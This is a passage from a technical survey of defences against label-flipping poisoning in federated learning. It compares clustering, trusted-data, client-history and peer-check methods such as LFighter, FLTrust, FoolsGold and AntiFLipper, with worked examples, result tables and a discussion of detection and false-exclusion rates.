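A malicious majority defeats any method that always keeps the larger cluster. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, DPFLA, which clusters with k-means, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 81.4% when 10% of clients sent updates forged by one particular attack, and 2.6% when 60% did. LFighter's density score could in principle survive a malicious majority, as in the second row of the invented example, but Jebreel and colleagues tested it only with up to 50% malicious clients. Random sampling can also give a single round a malicious majority when far fewer than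 half of all clients are malicious, as the earlier figures for rounds of five clients show.

#### Several flipped pairs

LFighter examines only two classes per round. This may be enough if all malicious clients apply the same flips, because any class they relabel can reveal them. But suppose three clients relabel airplanes as birds and three others relabel dogs as cats. If the server picks dog and cat as the suspect classes, the first three look honest. The server would keep averaging in their updates at least until airplane and bird had the largest gradients.

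Ma and colleagues designed their defence for attacks on several classes, which are a weakness of LFighter because it selects only two. Their defence clusters the gradients of the output-layer neurons and uses a combination of metrics to decide which cluster is malicious. They report better accuracy and robustness against label flipping than existing defences on their four datasets, especially when a high proportion of clients is malicious.

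#### Honest clients that lack a class

An honest client with no airplanes can resemble one that has relabelled its airplanes as birds, especially if the honest client holds many birds. Suppose half of its images are birds and the model gives each a probability of 0.6 for bird and 0.3 for airplane. Those images contribute −0.2 to the client's mean gradient for the bird bias and +0.15 for the airplane bias. These contributions have the same signs as those of the flipper in the earlier example, but are larger in magnitude. The flipper's 100 mislabelled airplanes among 1,000 images contribute −0.095 and +0.09. The weight gradients can still help tell the two clients apart, because they also depend on the features of the images, and birds usually have different features from airplanes. They help less for classes that look alike, such as dogs and cats.

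Jebreel and colleagues saw this resemblance in their plots. When each MNIST client held one class, the four clients that relabelled 7s as 1s formed a cluster very close to the honest clients with 1s. Their rule for this case depends on honest clients with the target class outnumbering malicious clients. In their test, which had ten clients per class, LFighter excluded no honest clients.

The case would be much harder if each of ten clients held only one class. No two honest clients would have similar updates, so HDBSCAN would probably leave most of them unclustered, and the server would discard them. If one client relabelled its 7s as 1s, its update would resemble that of the honest client that holds the 1s. The two could form the only cluster, and the server would then keep the attacker and discard eight honest clients.

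The two-cluster procedure could also exclude a rare class round after round. Suppose two of 20 hospitals hold every example of a disease. The model has not learned the disease yet, so the gradients for that class are large, and LFighter may pick it as a suspect class. K-means would then separate the two hospitals from the rest, and the server would discard their updates because they are few and similar. The model would still not have learned the disease, so the same thing could happen in the next round.

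Jebreel and colleagues claim that LFighter works regardless of how the data are distributed, but they tested it only on IID data, β = 1, and one class per client with ten clients per class. Peng and colleagues tested the range between the last two settings. Their results, given in the last section, are enough to reject the general claim, because LFighter fell several points behind plain averaging even when no client flipped labels.

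### GShield

*GShield* (2025) avoids splitting the clients in two during an attack by learning beforehand what normal updates look like. Training starts with a few "safe rounds", in which the server assumes that no client is malicious. In each of these rounds, it computes the cosine similarity between the clients' last-layer gradients, which measures how closely their directions agree. It splits the clients into two clusters with k-means and keeps the denser, larger one. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in that cluster, averaged over the safe rounds, define a normal distribution. In later rounds, the server accepts a client only if

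|similarity − μ| / σ ≤ z

for a chosen threshold z. With z = 2, a normal distribution would put about 5% of honest clients outside the limit, so the threshold itself sets a rate of false exclusion. When no client is malicious, the server can accept nearly everyone.

In the one-pair flipping tests mentioned earlier, the malicious clients joined only after the safe rounds. Half of the 50 clients took part in each round, and the data were uneven (β = 0.5). The table gives source-class recall (%) after five safe rounds. FLAME is an earlier clustering defence, and EMNIST here is a set of handwritten digits.

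| Dataset | Malicious clients | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 5% | 36.1 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 79.5 |
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 10% | 60.2 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 74.8 | 88.4 |
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 25% | 54.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25% | 80.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
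| EMNIST | 25% | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

GShield had the highest recall in all these settings, with the largest gains on network traffic. The improvement of 43% to 65% given in the abstract matches only the first row, where GShield leads the other methods by 43 to 65 points. For Fashion-MNIST with 25% malicious clients, the improvement is about 412% in the text, but the lead in the table is at most 12 points.

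The first two rows also suggest a lot of random variation. All four rivals did much better with 10% malicious clients than with 5%, although more malicious clients should have made the attack stronger. Which clients were malicious, and how many source-class examples they held, could easily have mattered more than how many there were. The comparison also omits plain averaging and the source-class recall of an unattacked model, so a reader cannot tell how much recall each defence lost to the attack and how much it lost by excluding clients.

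More safe rounds didn't reliably improve GShield's recall. With 25% malicious clients, its recall on EMNIST fell from 97.9% after five safe rounds to 91.9% after ten and 88.4% after 15. Between five and 15 safe rounds, recall fell from 76.8% to 62.3% on CIC-Darknet2020 but rose from 83.7% to 91.2% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The declines may have occurred because honest updates change as the model learns, so a profile from early rounds may fit later updates poorly.

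The main weakness is that the operator has to know that no client is malicious during the safe phase. An attacker who joins from the start could become part of the profile. The experiments didn't test this case.

### Combining coarse and fine clusters

In *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine two clustering methods in a defence called FLAC. They built it to stop backdoors but also tested it on label flipping.

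FLAC measures the distance between two clients from the angle between their models and the angle between their changes over the last three rounds. It gives the output layer more weight than the other layers, for example 1.5 times as much. A coarse step links all clients in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every point, and cuts the longest link to form two clusters. The server flags the tighter one. A fine step uses DBSCAN, another method that finds dense groups, and flags the cluster with the highest variance. The server removes clients that either step flagged, and limits the size of the remaining models before averaging them.

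FLAC has rules for two of the failures described above. If DBSCAN puts all clients in one cluster, the server assumes there are no attackers. If the two steps together flag more than half of the clients, the server skips the filtering, because Yuan and colleagues consider a malicious majority unrealistic. But in a round with few clients, a malicious majority can occur by chance, and the server would then accept every update it had flagged.

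The table shows overall accuracy in per cent under label flipping.

| Dataset | No attack | No defence | Krum | FoolsGold | Geometric median | FLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.20 | 44.19 | 75.34 | 84.65 | 85.10 | 88.43 |
| MNIST | 99.16 | 69.17 | 89.21 | 96.17 | 96.83 | 98.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.79 | 65.39 | 68.44 | 79.08 | 56.53 | 81.94 |

FLAC was the most accurate defence on all three datasets. Without a defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 45 points, far more than the loss of a single class could explain. Yuan and colleagues cite LFighter's paper for the attack, but their main text gives neither the flipped classes nor the malicious fraction. The results therefore show that FLAC protects against some severe form of label flipping, but not that it protects against the stealthy one-pair flip LFighter was designed to detect, which should leave a much smaller trace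 in the clients' updates.

The evidence about FLAC's detection comes from backdoor attacks on time series, such as sensor readings, where it rejected more than 90% of the attackers. On one dataset, the coarse step found 170 attackers and the fine step 165, with 122 found by both, for a total of 213. Rejecting every client that either step flags catches more attackers than using one step alone, but it also removes from the average any honest client that either step flags by mistake.

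### EnCAgg and known honest clients

EnCAgg relies on a small number of clients, at least two, that the server knows to be honest, instead of assuming an honest majority. The server reduces all gradients to two principal components and measures the distances between the known honest clients. It uses one of the shorter distances as the radius for DBSCAN, which groups points that lie close enough together. The server then treats the cluster containing the known honest clients as honest, even if a malicious cluster is larger.

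Honest clients with unusual data may lie just outside that cluster. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points near the cluster's edge, and the server runs DBSCAN again. An outlying client can then join the cluster through these points, which the server discards before averaging. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on news recommendation, removing the artificial points lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, while skipping the reduction to two components lowered it by about 0.7.

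On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, EnCAgg reached 81.57% accuracy without an attack, compared with 82.03% for plain averaging. When up to 60% of clients sent forged updates in a given round, its accuracy stayed above 80% under all three attacks tested. FLTrust, which compares client updates with an update trained on the server's own data, reached 79.4% under one attack but only about 20% under the other two.

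None of these results concerns label flipping. Zhang and colleagues assume that malicious clients leave their data unchanged and alter their gradients directly. There is also reason to doubt that EnCAgg would work against label flipping, because it computes principal components of the whole gradient. On CIFAR-10 it uses ResNet18, the network in which Jebreel and colleagues found that the first two components of whole updates did not separate label flippers from honest clients. However, EnCAgg's clients send the gradient of one batch rather than the result of several passes, so only a test could show whether the method would fail in the same way. A natural variant to include would apply EnCAgg's clustering to the output layer alone.

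The choice of known honest clients as references also determines which honest data the model can learn from. In the first filtering step, the server drops any member of the honest cluster that lies more than three radii from every reference. A hospital with the only cases of a disease could therefore be left out of the average unless it, or a hospital with similar patients, is a reference.

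## Finding malicious clients with trusted data, client history and peer checks

EnCAgg relies on a few clients that the server already knows are honest. Other defences use a small, correctly labelled dataset, a record of what each client sent in earlier rounds, or tests that compare clients with one another. This evidence can help identify malicious clients when the updates alone are not enough. For example, if half of the clients reverse their labels, a server that only compares updates has to guess which half is honest, but it could find out using a few correctly labelled images.

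### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and train on it as a client would. They consider about 100 examples practical, since people can label that many by hand. Each round has four steps.

1. The server trains the current model on the root dataset, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate as the clients, which gives it an update of its own, g₀.
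2. It gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score of max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)). The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point apart.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores, and applies the result to the model.

The server leaves g₀ itself out of the average, because a small root dataset may not represent the clients' data.

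Suppose a model has two parameters. The first helps it recognise every class, and the second raises the score of airplanes. The server's update is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. One client is honest and the other relabels airplanes as birds.

| Client | Update | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (8, 6) | 10 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| Label flipper | (24, −7) | 25 | 0.35 | (4.8, −1.4) |

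A plain average would be (16, −0.5), which lowers the airplane score. FLTrust returns about (4.2, 1.8), which raises it. But the malicious client keeps 27% of the weight, because its update is wrong in only one of the two parameters. If it had sent (−24, 7), its trust score would have been 0.

Every update with a positive score points within 90° of the server's update g₀, so the weighted average can never point against g₀, however many clients are malicious. Cao and colleagues use this kind of limit to prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients. The main term in the bound grows roughly with √(d / |D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| is the size of the root dataset, so halving that term takes four times as many root examples. The proof assumes a loss with a single minimum, one gradient step per round, and clients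 and a server that all draw their data from the same distribution. The first assumption fails for neural networks, and the last fails when data is uneven across clients.

A convolutional network trained with FLTrust on one version of MNIST had an error rate of 0.04 under every attack tested, including label flipping, the same as plain averaging without an attack. Since the two rates agree to two decimals, flipping one class's labels to another could have lowered recall on the flipped class by at most about ten points, unless other classes improved. The error rate was still 0.04 when 60% of clients colluded in a forgery attack optimised against FLTrust.

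FLTrust does much worse with uneven data. Li and colleagues tracked the weights it gave clients in the experiment described earlier, where five of 20 clients relabelled 5s as 8s. With IID data, the malicious clients' weight fell gradually to zero by round 90 of 100. With strongly uneven data, each malicious client still had 2% of the weight in the last round, or 10% in total, and the model recognised none of the 5s. It also recognised none of the 8s, which nobody had relabelled, probably because the honest groups received unequal weights too. In every round, FLTrust scores clients whose data resemble the root dataset higher than clients with unusual data.

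Another problem is that, in large networks, a trust score based on the whole update can hardly distinguish a poisoned update from an honest one. Jebreel and colleagues found that, on ResNet18, relabelling cats as dogs turned a client's whole update by only 0.41°. If the honest update lies at 60° to the server's, its trust score is 0.5, and the poisoned version scores between 0.494 and 0.506. FLTrust avoids this problem when clients train only the last layer, as in *Federated Art Chase*. There, a root dataset of 1,000 drawings cut the attack success rate from 12.6% to 0.8%, but gave no protection when every client was malicious.

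FLGT (2025) applies a trust signal to the last layer of a full network, where false labels leave the clearest trace. According to *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026), FLGT builds this signal from the similarities among clients' last-layer updates, then uses it to identify suspicious updates and rescale them. Unlike the root dataset in FLTrust, this signal depends on the clients, so it is only as reliable as they are.

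### Testing each client's model on clean data

The server can also use clean data to test each client's model. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, the server calculates each submitted model's loss on its clean examples and splits the losses into two groups with k-means, using the lowest and highest losses as the starting centers. It then averages the models in the low-loss group. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

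The argument for this method holds if at least one client is honest. Suppose the loss on the server's data differs from the true loss by at most ε for any model. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest measured loss, that loss can't exceed the honest models' average measured loss. The chosen model's true loss is then at most 2ε above the honest models' average true loss. However, the actual method averages a group of models instead of keeping one, so a malicious model with a fairly low loss can still enter the average.

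The experiments used ten clients with IID data. Five of them reversed all their labels from round 15 of 50 onward. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the rounds after the attack began and over three runs.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 67.3 | 89.2 | 98.4 |
| Mean | 31.8 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Median | 33.2 | 35.8 | 41.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.1 | 43.1 | 49.8 |
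| Loss-based clustering | 64.9 | 88.7 | 98.4 |

Multi-Krum's accuracy on MNIST fluctuated sharply between rounds and averaged about 50%, as one would expect if it picked the honest half of the clients in half of the rounds. Loss-based clustering kept almost all of its accuracy on the two easier datasets and lost about two points on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of plain averaging, even though k-means always produces a group to discard.

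With uneven data, an honest client's model can have a higher loss than a malicious client's. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on images of classes it knows and 3 on classes it gets wrong. A client that relabels one of ten classes sends a model with an average loss of 0.39. An honest client that holds only seven classes, and whose model has forgotten the other three during local training, sends one with a loss of 0.97. If the remaining clients are at 0.1, k-means groups the malicious client with them and isolates the honest one. The paper leaves uneven data to future work, along with rounds in which only some clients take part.

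### Testing class by class

Li and colleagues check each class separately, so that a client can't hide a bad result on one class behind good results on the others. Their honest-score selection scheme gives more weight to classes on which the shared model does poorly. The server calculates each class's risk, which is 1 minus the shared model's recall on that class. It then multiplies the client's own recall on each class by that class's risk, and the sum over all classes is the client's honest score.

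| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Average recall | Honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model's recall | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.45 | – |
| Risk | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Client 1's recall | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| Client 4's recall | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.09 |

In this example from Li and colleagues, the two clients have the same average recall, but client 4 scores lower because it is weak on class 1. The shared model is worst at that class, which makes it the most likely target of an attack. The server averages only the highest-scoring clients, and it has to know the share of malicious clients to decide how many to keep.

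If a flipper and an honest client differ only in their recall on the source class, their scores differ by that gap in recall times the risk of the class. Suppose the flipper's model recognises 10% of 5s and the honest client's recognises 70%. Their scores differ by 0.48 when the shared model recognises only 20% of 5s, but by 0.06 when it recognises 90%. On uneven data, honest clients' scores could easily differ by more than 0.06. The scheme is therefore most reliable once the attack has started to work, and a flipper may be included in the average before then. In one test on Fashion-MNIST, malicious clients were included only twice during training.

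The main comparison had 20 clients, some of which relabelled Fashion-MNIST sandals as bags. Each client drew 80% of its data from the classes it specialised in. The table gives accuracy on sandals in per cent.

| Method | 15% malicious | 25% malicious | 35% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest score | 71.1 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| FLTrust | 36.6 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Median | 53.9 | 34.5 | 0 |
| Krum | 53.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
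| Trimmed mean | 28.9 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

The large advantage also held on MNIST, where the scheme reached 66% accuracy on 5s at a bias of 90%, while FLTrust reached 0%. But the scheme doesn't protect every class. When the attackers relabelled two classes of Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on shirts, which they hadn't relabelled, was as low as 17%, compared with 40% for plain averaging on IID data without an attack.

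The models were also far from fully trained. Without an attack, plain averaging on IID MNIST reached only 84.5% accuracy after 100 rounds, while honest-score selection reached up to 88.3% on uneven data under attack. Removing attackers alone can hardly make a defence more accurate than an unattacked run on easier data, so part of the defence's lead probably comes from faster early learning. Longer runs would show how much of the lead lasts.

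### How much clean data the server needs

The methods used widely varying amounts of clean data. Cao and colleagues report good results with fewer than 100 examples. Li and colleagues set the clean dataset at 5% of the training data, or 3,000 images for MNIST, the same amount each of their 20 clients holds. Loss-based clustering used the test images left over after measuring accuracy, about 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for the other two datasets.

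A class-by-class check needs more data than an overall one. If a model recognises 80% of a class, the standard error of its measured recall is about 13 points with ten examples of that class and 2.3 points with 300. A root dataset of 100 images, ten per class, could reveal a client whose model gets every image of a 5 wrong, but not one whose recall on 5s has dropped by 15 points.

The clean data also have to cover the class under attack. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works as long as the root dataset doesn't differ too much from the clients' combined data. Li and colleagues show that honest-score selection still separates malicious from honest clients if the clean data have wrong labels in other classes, but loses its guarantee if the wrong labels are in the source class. A hospital federation would therefore need verified cases of each disease, including the rare ones that only one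 or two members treat.

Testing models is also more work for the server than comparing updates. With 20 clients and 3,000 clean images, the server must classify 60,000 images per round for honest-score selection, as many as in the MNIST training set. With FLTrust, it needs only one extra training run per round, the same size as a client's, and one comparison per client.

Neither loss-based clustering nor honest-score selection was compared with a model trained only on the clean data. An operator with thousands of representative examples should make that comparison first to see how much the clients contribute.

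### FoolsGold and client history

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed FoolsGold for an attacker who runs many clients, but first showed that an attack can succeed with few. Ten honest clients, each holding images of a different MNIST digit, trained a single-layer model alongside malicious clients that held 1s labelled as 7s. One malicious client reduced accuracy on 1s from 96.5% to 60.7%, and two reduced it to zero. If every client counts equally, the flipped share of the 1s was 50% with one malicious client and 67% with two. These results fit the 50% argument better than the weak result at 64.3% in *Federated Art Chase* does, probably because the clients here sent an update after each gradient step.

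FoolsGold needs no clean data and no estimate of the number of attackers. It assumes that clients working towards the same false label send more similar updates than honest clients do. In each round, the server takes these steps.

1. It adds up all the updates each client has sent so far. Updates from small batches are noisy, and the noise partly cancels in the sum.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of sums, giving more weight to the output-layer parameters that matter most to predictions. Each client's highest similarity with any other client is v.
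3. It reduces some similarities to protect honest clients, a step called pardoning. If client j has a higher v than client i, the server multiplies their similarity by vᵢ / vⱼ when it scores client i.
4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 and divides all the results by the largest one, which gives a score α between 0 and 1.
5. It converts α to ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1, and multiplies the client's update by the result. Clients with α below about 0.38 lose all influence, and those above about 0.62 keep all of it.

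Suppose clients A and B relabel airplanes as birds, and the similarity of their sums is 0.95. Client C is honest and holds mostly birds, so its similarity with both A and B is 0.7. Client D is honest and has a similarity of 0.2 with both A and B and 0.1 with C.

| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | α | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, flippers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
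| C, honest, mostly birds | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| D, honest | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

Pardoning gives C about half the full weight, so the model still learns from C's birds. Without pardoning, C's α would be 0.375 and its weight would be zero.

Uneven data help FoolsGold because honest clients with different classes send different updates. More attackers help as well, since each one adds another near-copy for the server to find. FoolsGold stopped an attack in which 990 malicious clients joined ten honest ones. In another test, with five malicious clients and ten honest ones, the attack success rate stayed below 1% on both MNIST and face photographs, at every data split tested from one class per client to fully IID. Multi-Krum failed once malicious clients made up more than a third of the federation.

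FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, which has no other attacker to resemble. On network-traffic data, it also penalised an honest client that resembled the attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a method such as Multi-Krum that can handle a few attackers.

FoolsGold can also fail when honest clients have similar data, though the evidence conflicts. In the label-swapping tests by Rahman and colleagues, its accuracy on MNIST averaged 0.36% with IID data and 3.58% at β = 1. They attribute the low accuracy at β = 1 to differences between honest clients, but that cannot explain the even lower accuracy on IID data. A more likely cause is the similarity of honest updates, which Jebreel and colleagues blamed for FoolsGold's failure in their own IID tests.

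The division in step 4 shows how this can happen. Suppose honest clients have a highest similarity of 0.995 and flippers 0.98. Subtracting from 1 gives 0.005 and 0.02, and dividing by the larger value gives 0.25 and 1. The honest clients lose all their weight and the flippers keep theirs, although the updates within each group are almost identical. Fung and colleagues' clients sent an update after each batch of about 50 images, so random noise made even IID clients' updates differ. Rahman and colleagues' clients made three passes over 600 images, which averages out much of that noise.

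Most of Fung and colleagues' experiments compared only the current round's updates, so they don't show how much client history adds. The history is also hard to collect in a cross-device federation, where the server doesn't track individual phones. The operator of a cross-silo federation can keep it easily, but an attacker there is more likely to control a single member, which is the case FoolsGold handles worst. FoolsGold's server time was modest in Rahman and colleagues' measurements, at 9.4 milliseconds per round on MNIST compared with 4.6 for plain averaging.

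### Clients that test the shared model

In AntiFLipper, a defence by Rahman and colleagues, a protected program on each client tests the shared model on the client's own labelled examples before each round of training and reports the accuracy. The shared model mostly reflects honest labels, so it should have low accuracy on false ones.

Each client's trust starts at 1/N, where N is the number of clients. The server squares the difference between each client's reported accuracy and the average accuracy, then multiplies it by 0.1. It adds the result to the client's trust if the accuracy is above average and subtracts it if not. It sets negative trust values to zero, rescales them all to add up to 1, and uses them as aggregation weights. From round 3, it counts the rounds in which a client's trust is below 0.0005 and permanently excludes the client after six such rounds.

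If 40% of clients swap their labels, as in the tests, and the shared model is 95% accurate on true labels and 5% on swapped ones, the average reported accuracy is 59%. Each malicious client reports 54 points less than that and loses about 0.029 of trust. With 100 clients, trust starts at 0.01, so one round removes all of it, and the server could exclude these clients in round 8. In the experiments on MNIST, the server had found all 40 malicious clients by round 9 with IID data and by round 11 at β = 1, without excluding any honest client.

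On CIFAR-10 at β = 1, AntiFLipper had the highest average accuracy of the nine methods, 68.23%, followed by LFighter at 64.58%. That lead may be partly chance. AntiFLipper's average accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 rose from 70.09% to 74.81% when clients tested the model on only a tenth of their data, and testing on less data shouldn't improve the model by almost five points.

The server takes 3 milliseconds per round on MNIST, compared with 120 for LFighter. This is less than plain averaging takes, because the server has fewer models to average after excluding the malicious clients. Each client does about 11% more computation if it tests on all its data, or 1% more if it tests on a tenth, and sends one extra number.

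A one-pair flip would be much harder to detect. If a tenth of a client's images carry the false label, its reported accuracy falls by about 8 points. With 40% malicious clients, its accuracy is then about 5 points below the average, and it loses roughly 0.0002 of trust per round. If we ignore the rescaling, its trust would take about 40 rounds to reach the threshold. An honest client with mostly hard images, whose accuracy is 30 points below the average, would lose 0.009 per round and reach the threshold in two rounds. Rahman and colleagues did not test data more uneven than β = 1, and they warn that persistent skew can lead the server to exclude honest clients.

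The method also depends on clients reporting their accuracy truthfully. A malicious client that can report a false accuracy close to the average escapes detection, so the operator needs secure hardware or another way to protect the program.

### Comparing each client with its peers

Shrestha and Joshi designed their method for semi-decentralised learning, in which the coordinator can rotate or serve only one cluster of clients. The coordinator holds 1,000 clean images. It applies each client's update to the shared model separately and records the change in accuracy on those images. An honest update from unusual data can lower accuracy when applied alone, so the coordinator doesn't require an improvement. It compares each change with those of the other clients in the round:

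z = (change − median change) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the changes from their median. Suppose ten clients change accuracy by −15, −12, −1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. The median is 0 and the MAD is 0.75, so z is about −13 and −11 for the first two clients and −0.9 for the third. The coordinator rejects updates with z below −3.5, which removes the first two clients. A rule that required an improvement, or at least no loss, would also have removed the third and fourth clients.

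The coordinator also rejects updates that are much longer than usual or point away from the coordinate-wise median of the round's updates. It keeps a trust score for each client, based 40% on the current accuracy result, 30% on the update's length and direction, 20% on past results and 10% on recent participation. It then combines the remaining updates using a trimmed mean weighted by trust.

In the tests, ten of the 50 MNIST clients shifted every label by one. Each of the 100 rounds included ten clients. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs. "Trust weights only" means that the coordinator weighted the updates by trust but rejected none.

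| Method | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.8 ± 32.8 | 79.6 ± 17.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5 ± 28.3 | 89.4 ± 10.4 |
| Trust weights only | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 96.4 ± 1.4 |
| Trust weights and screening | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 95.3 ± 1.6 |

Trust weights alone were enough to protect accuracy. Screening rejected 95.8% of malicious updates at β = 0.5 and 88.6% at β = 0.1, but it also rejected 9.7% and 23.1% of honest ones. An average round had eight honest clients and two malicious ones, so about half of the updates that screening rejected at β = 0.1 were honest. Screening is useful mainly when accepting an update has other consequences, such as paying the client for it.

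The median is a reliable reference only when most clients in a round are honest. If ten of 50 clients are malicious and each round uses ten clients, at least half of a round's clients are malicious in about 1.8% of rounds. Shrestha and Joshi didn't vary the thresholds or the malicious fraction, and they make no claim about running time. The coordinator classifies 10,000 clean images per round to test ten updates.

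### The methods side by side

The table gives the highest fraction that each method withstood in the tests described above. These fractions come from tests with different datasets, models and flip rules, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the server needs | Malicious clients withstood | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | About 100 clean examples | 60%, with forged updates | Lost the source class in Li and colleagues' tests |
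| Loss-based clustering | 4,000 to 5,000 clean images, and every client in every round | 50% | No tests |
| Honest-score selection | 3,000 clean images covering every class, and the share of malicious clients | 35% | Kept the source class at 80% and 90% bias, but some other classes did badly |
| FoolsGold | Each client's updates, over many rounds if it uses history | 99%, but weak against one | Worked with one class per client, failed on similar honest clients |
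| AntiFLipper | Truthful accuracy reports from clients | 40% | Worked at β = 1, no tests with stronger skew |
| Peer-relative screening | 1,000 clean images and a trust record for each client | 20% | Rejected 23% of honest updates at β = 0.1 |

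## Judging whether a defence works

A defence that keeps the model accurate may still shut out many honest clients, and counting them needs its own measures.

### Detection and false exclusion

In a federation of 1,000 clients, ten of them malicious, a server's detector that flags 95% of malicious clients and 5% of honest ones will flag on average 9.5 malicious clients and 49.5 honest ones.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
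|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (true positive rate) | Malicious clients flagged / all malicious clients | 9.5 / 10 = 95% |
| False-exclusion rate | Honest clients flagged / all honest clients | 49.5 / 990 = 5% |
| Precision | Malicious clients flagged / all clients flagged | 9.5 / 59 = 16% |

Five out of six flagged clients are honest, although the detector is right about 95% of each group, because there are 99 times as many honest clients to be wrong about. With detection rate r, false-exclusion rate f and malicious fraction δ,

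precision = rδ / (rδ + f(1 − δ))

The same detector has a precision of 95% when half of clients are malicious, 83% when 20% are, 16% when 1% are and 2% when 0.1% are. Most published tests use fractions near the top of this range, so their precision figures are a poor guide to precision in a large federation with few attackers.

How much this matters depends on what the server does with flagged clients. If it only leaves their updates out of one round, the malicious share of the remaining clients falls from 1% to 0.05%, which is usually worth losing a twentieth of the honest updates. If the operator bans flagged clients or refuses to pay them, most of those it penalises are honest. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-exclusion rate would have to fall below 1%.

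Banning clients only after repeated flags protects honest clients less than it seems to, because a client with unusual data is unusual in every round and tends to be flagged repeatedly. If a detector instead wrongly flagged 5% of honest clients in each round, independently of earlier rounds, 64% of them would receive at least one flag in 20 rounds, but only about one in 90 million would receive ten or more. A ban after ten flags would be very safe in that case.

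### Who pays for false exclusions

An average false-exclusion rate can hide the exclusion of most clients that hold a rare class. Suppose 20 of the 990 honest clients in the example hold all the examples of that class. If the detector flags 12 of those 20 and 38 of the other 970, its false-exclusion rate is still 5%, but the model learns the rare class from only eight clients. Shrestha and Joshi's figure of 23% of honest updates rejected at β = 0.1 is also an average, so it could hide the same problem.

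The filter can even strengthen the attack. Let it remove a share r of the false labels on a class and a share g of the true ones. The flipped share q then becomes

q′ = q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − g))

which is larger than q whenever g exceeds r. With q = 30%, r = 50% and g = 80%, the new share is 52%. By the 50% argument, plain averaging would have kept the class, and the defence loses it.

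A test should report false exclusions separately for clients that hold rare classes. It should also report recall for each class with the defence on and no attack.

### Honest mistakes

A false label has the same effect on training whether the client meant it or not. In malware detection, people who label the apps on their own phones may mistake stealthy malware for harmless software, or harmless software that keeps crashing for malware, while a malware author may mislabel apps deliberately so that the model misses a particular program. Augello, De Paola and Lo Re, in *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, distinguish honest clients with correct labels, noisy clients that mislabel some apps by mistake, and malicious clients that invert every label. Their method, Fed-RoSeC, isolates suspicious clients and then corrects their labels.

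1. All clients train together for some rounds. The server then measures the distance between every two clients' latest models, taking both length and direction into account, and sorts the distances into low, medium and high.
2. It groups clients with similar patterns of distances into √N clusters, which means ten clusters for 100 clients. It scores each cluster by its average distance to the clients outside it and sorts the scores into three bands. The middle band should contain the noisy clients.
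3. It decides which of the two outer bands is honest from the shape of the distribution of distances, on the assumption that honest clients differ more from one another than label flippers do.
4. The honest clients retrain the shared model. Each isolated client computes the model's loss on its own examples and relabels those whose loss makes a false label at least 19 times as likely as a true one. Once its labels look clean enough, it rejoins the training.
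5. Clients that still look bad at the end take all their labels from the model. Everyone then trains together with plain averaging.

Augello and colleagues ran their experiments on 78,137 Android apps, training on those released before 2016 and testing on later ones. Noisy clients with 20% of their labels wrong sent updates almost indistinguishable from those of honest clients. Very noisy clients sometimes ended up in the malicious clusters. The server can therefore estimate how inaccurate a client's labels are, but it cannot determine the cause.

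In the simulations, the correction reduced the share of wrong labels from about 20%, 55% and 76% to under 10% in each case. FedCorr, a method that corrects labels without looking for attackers, made the labels worse in the two harder cases because its model had learned from mostly wrong labels. With few wrong labels, the two methods were about equally accurate.

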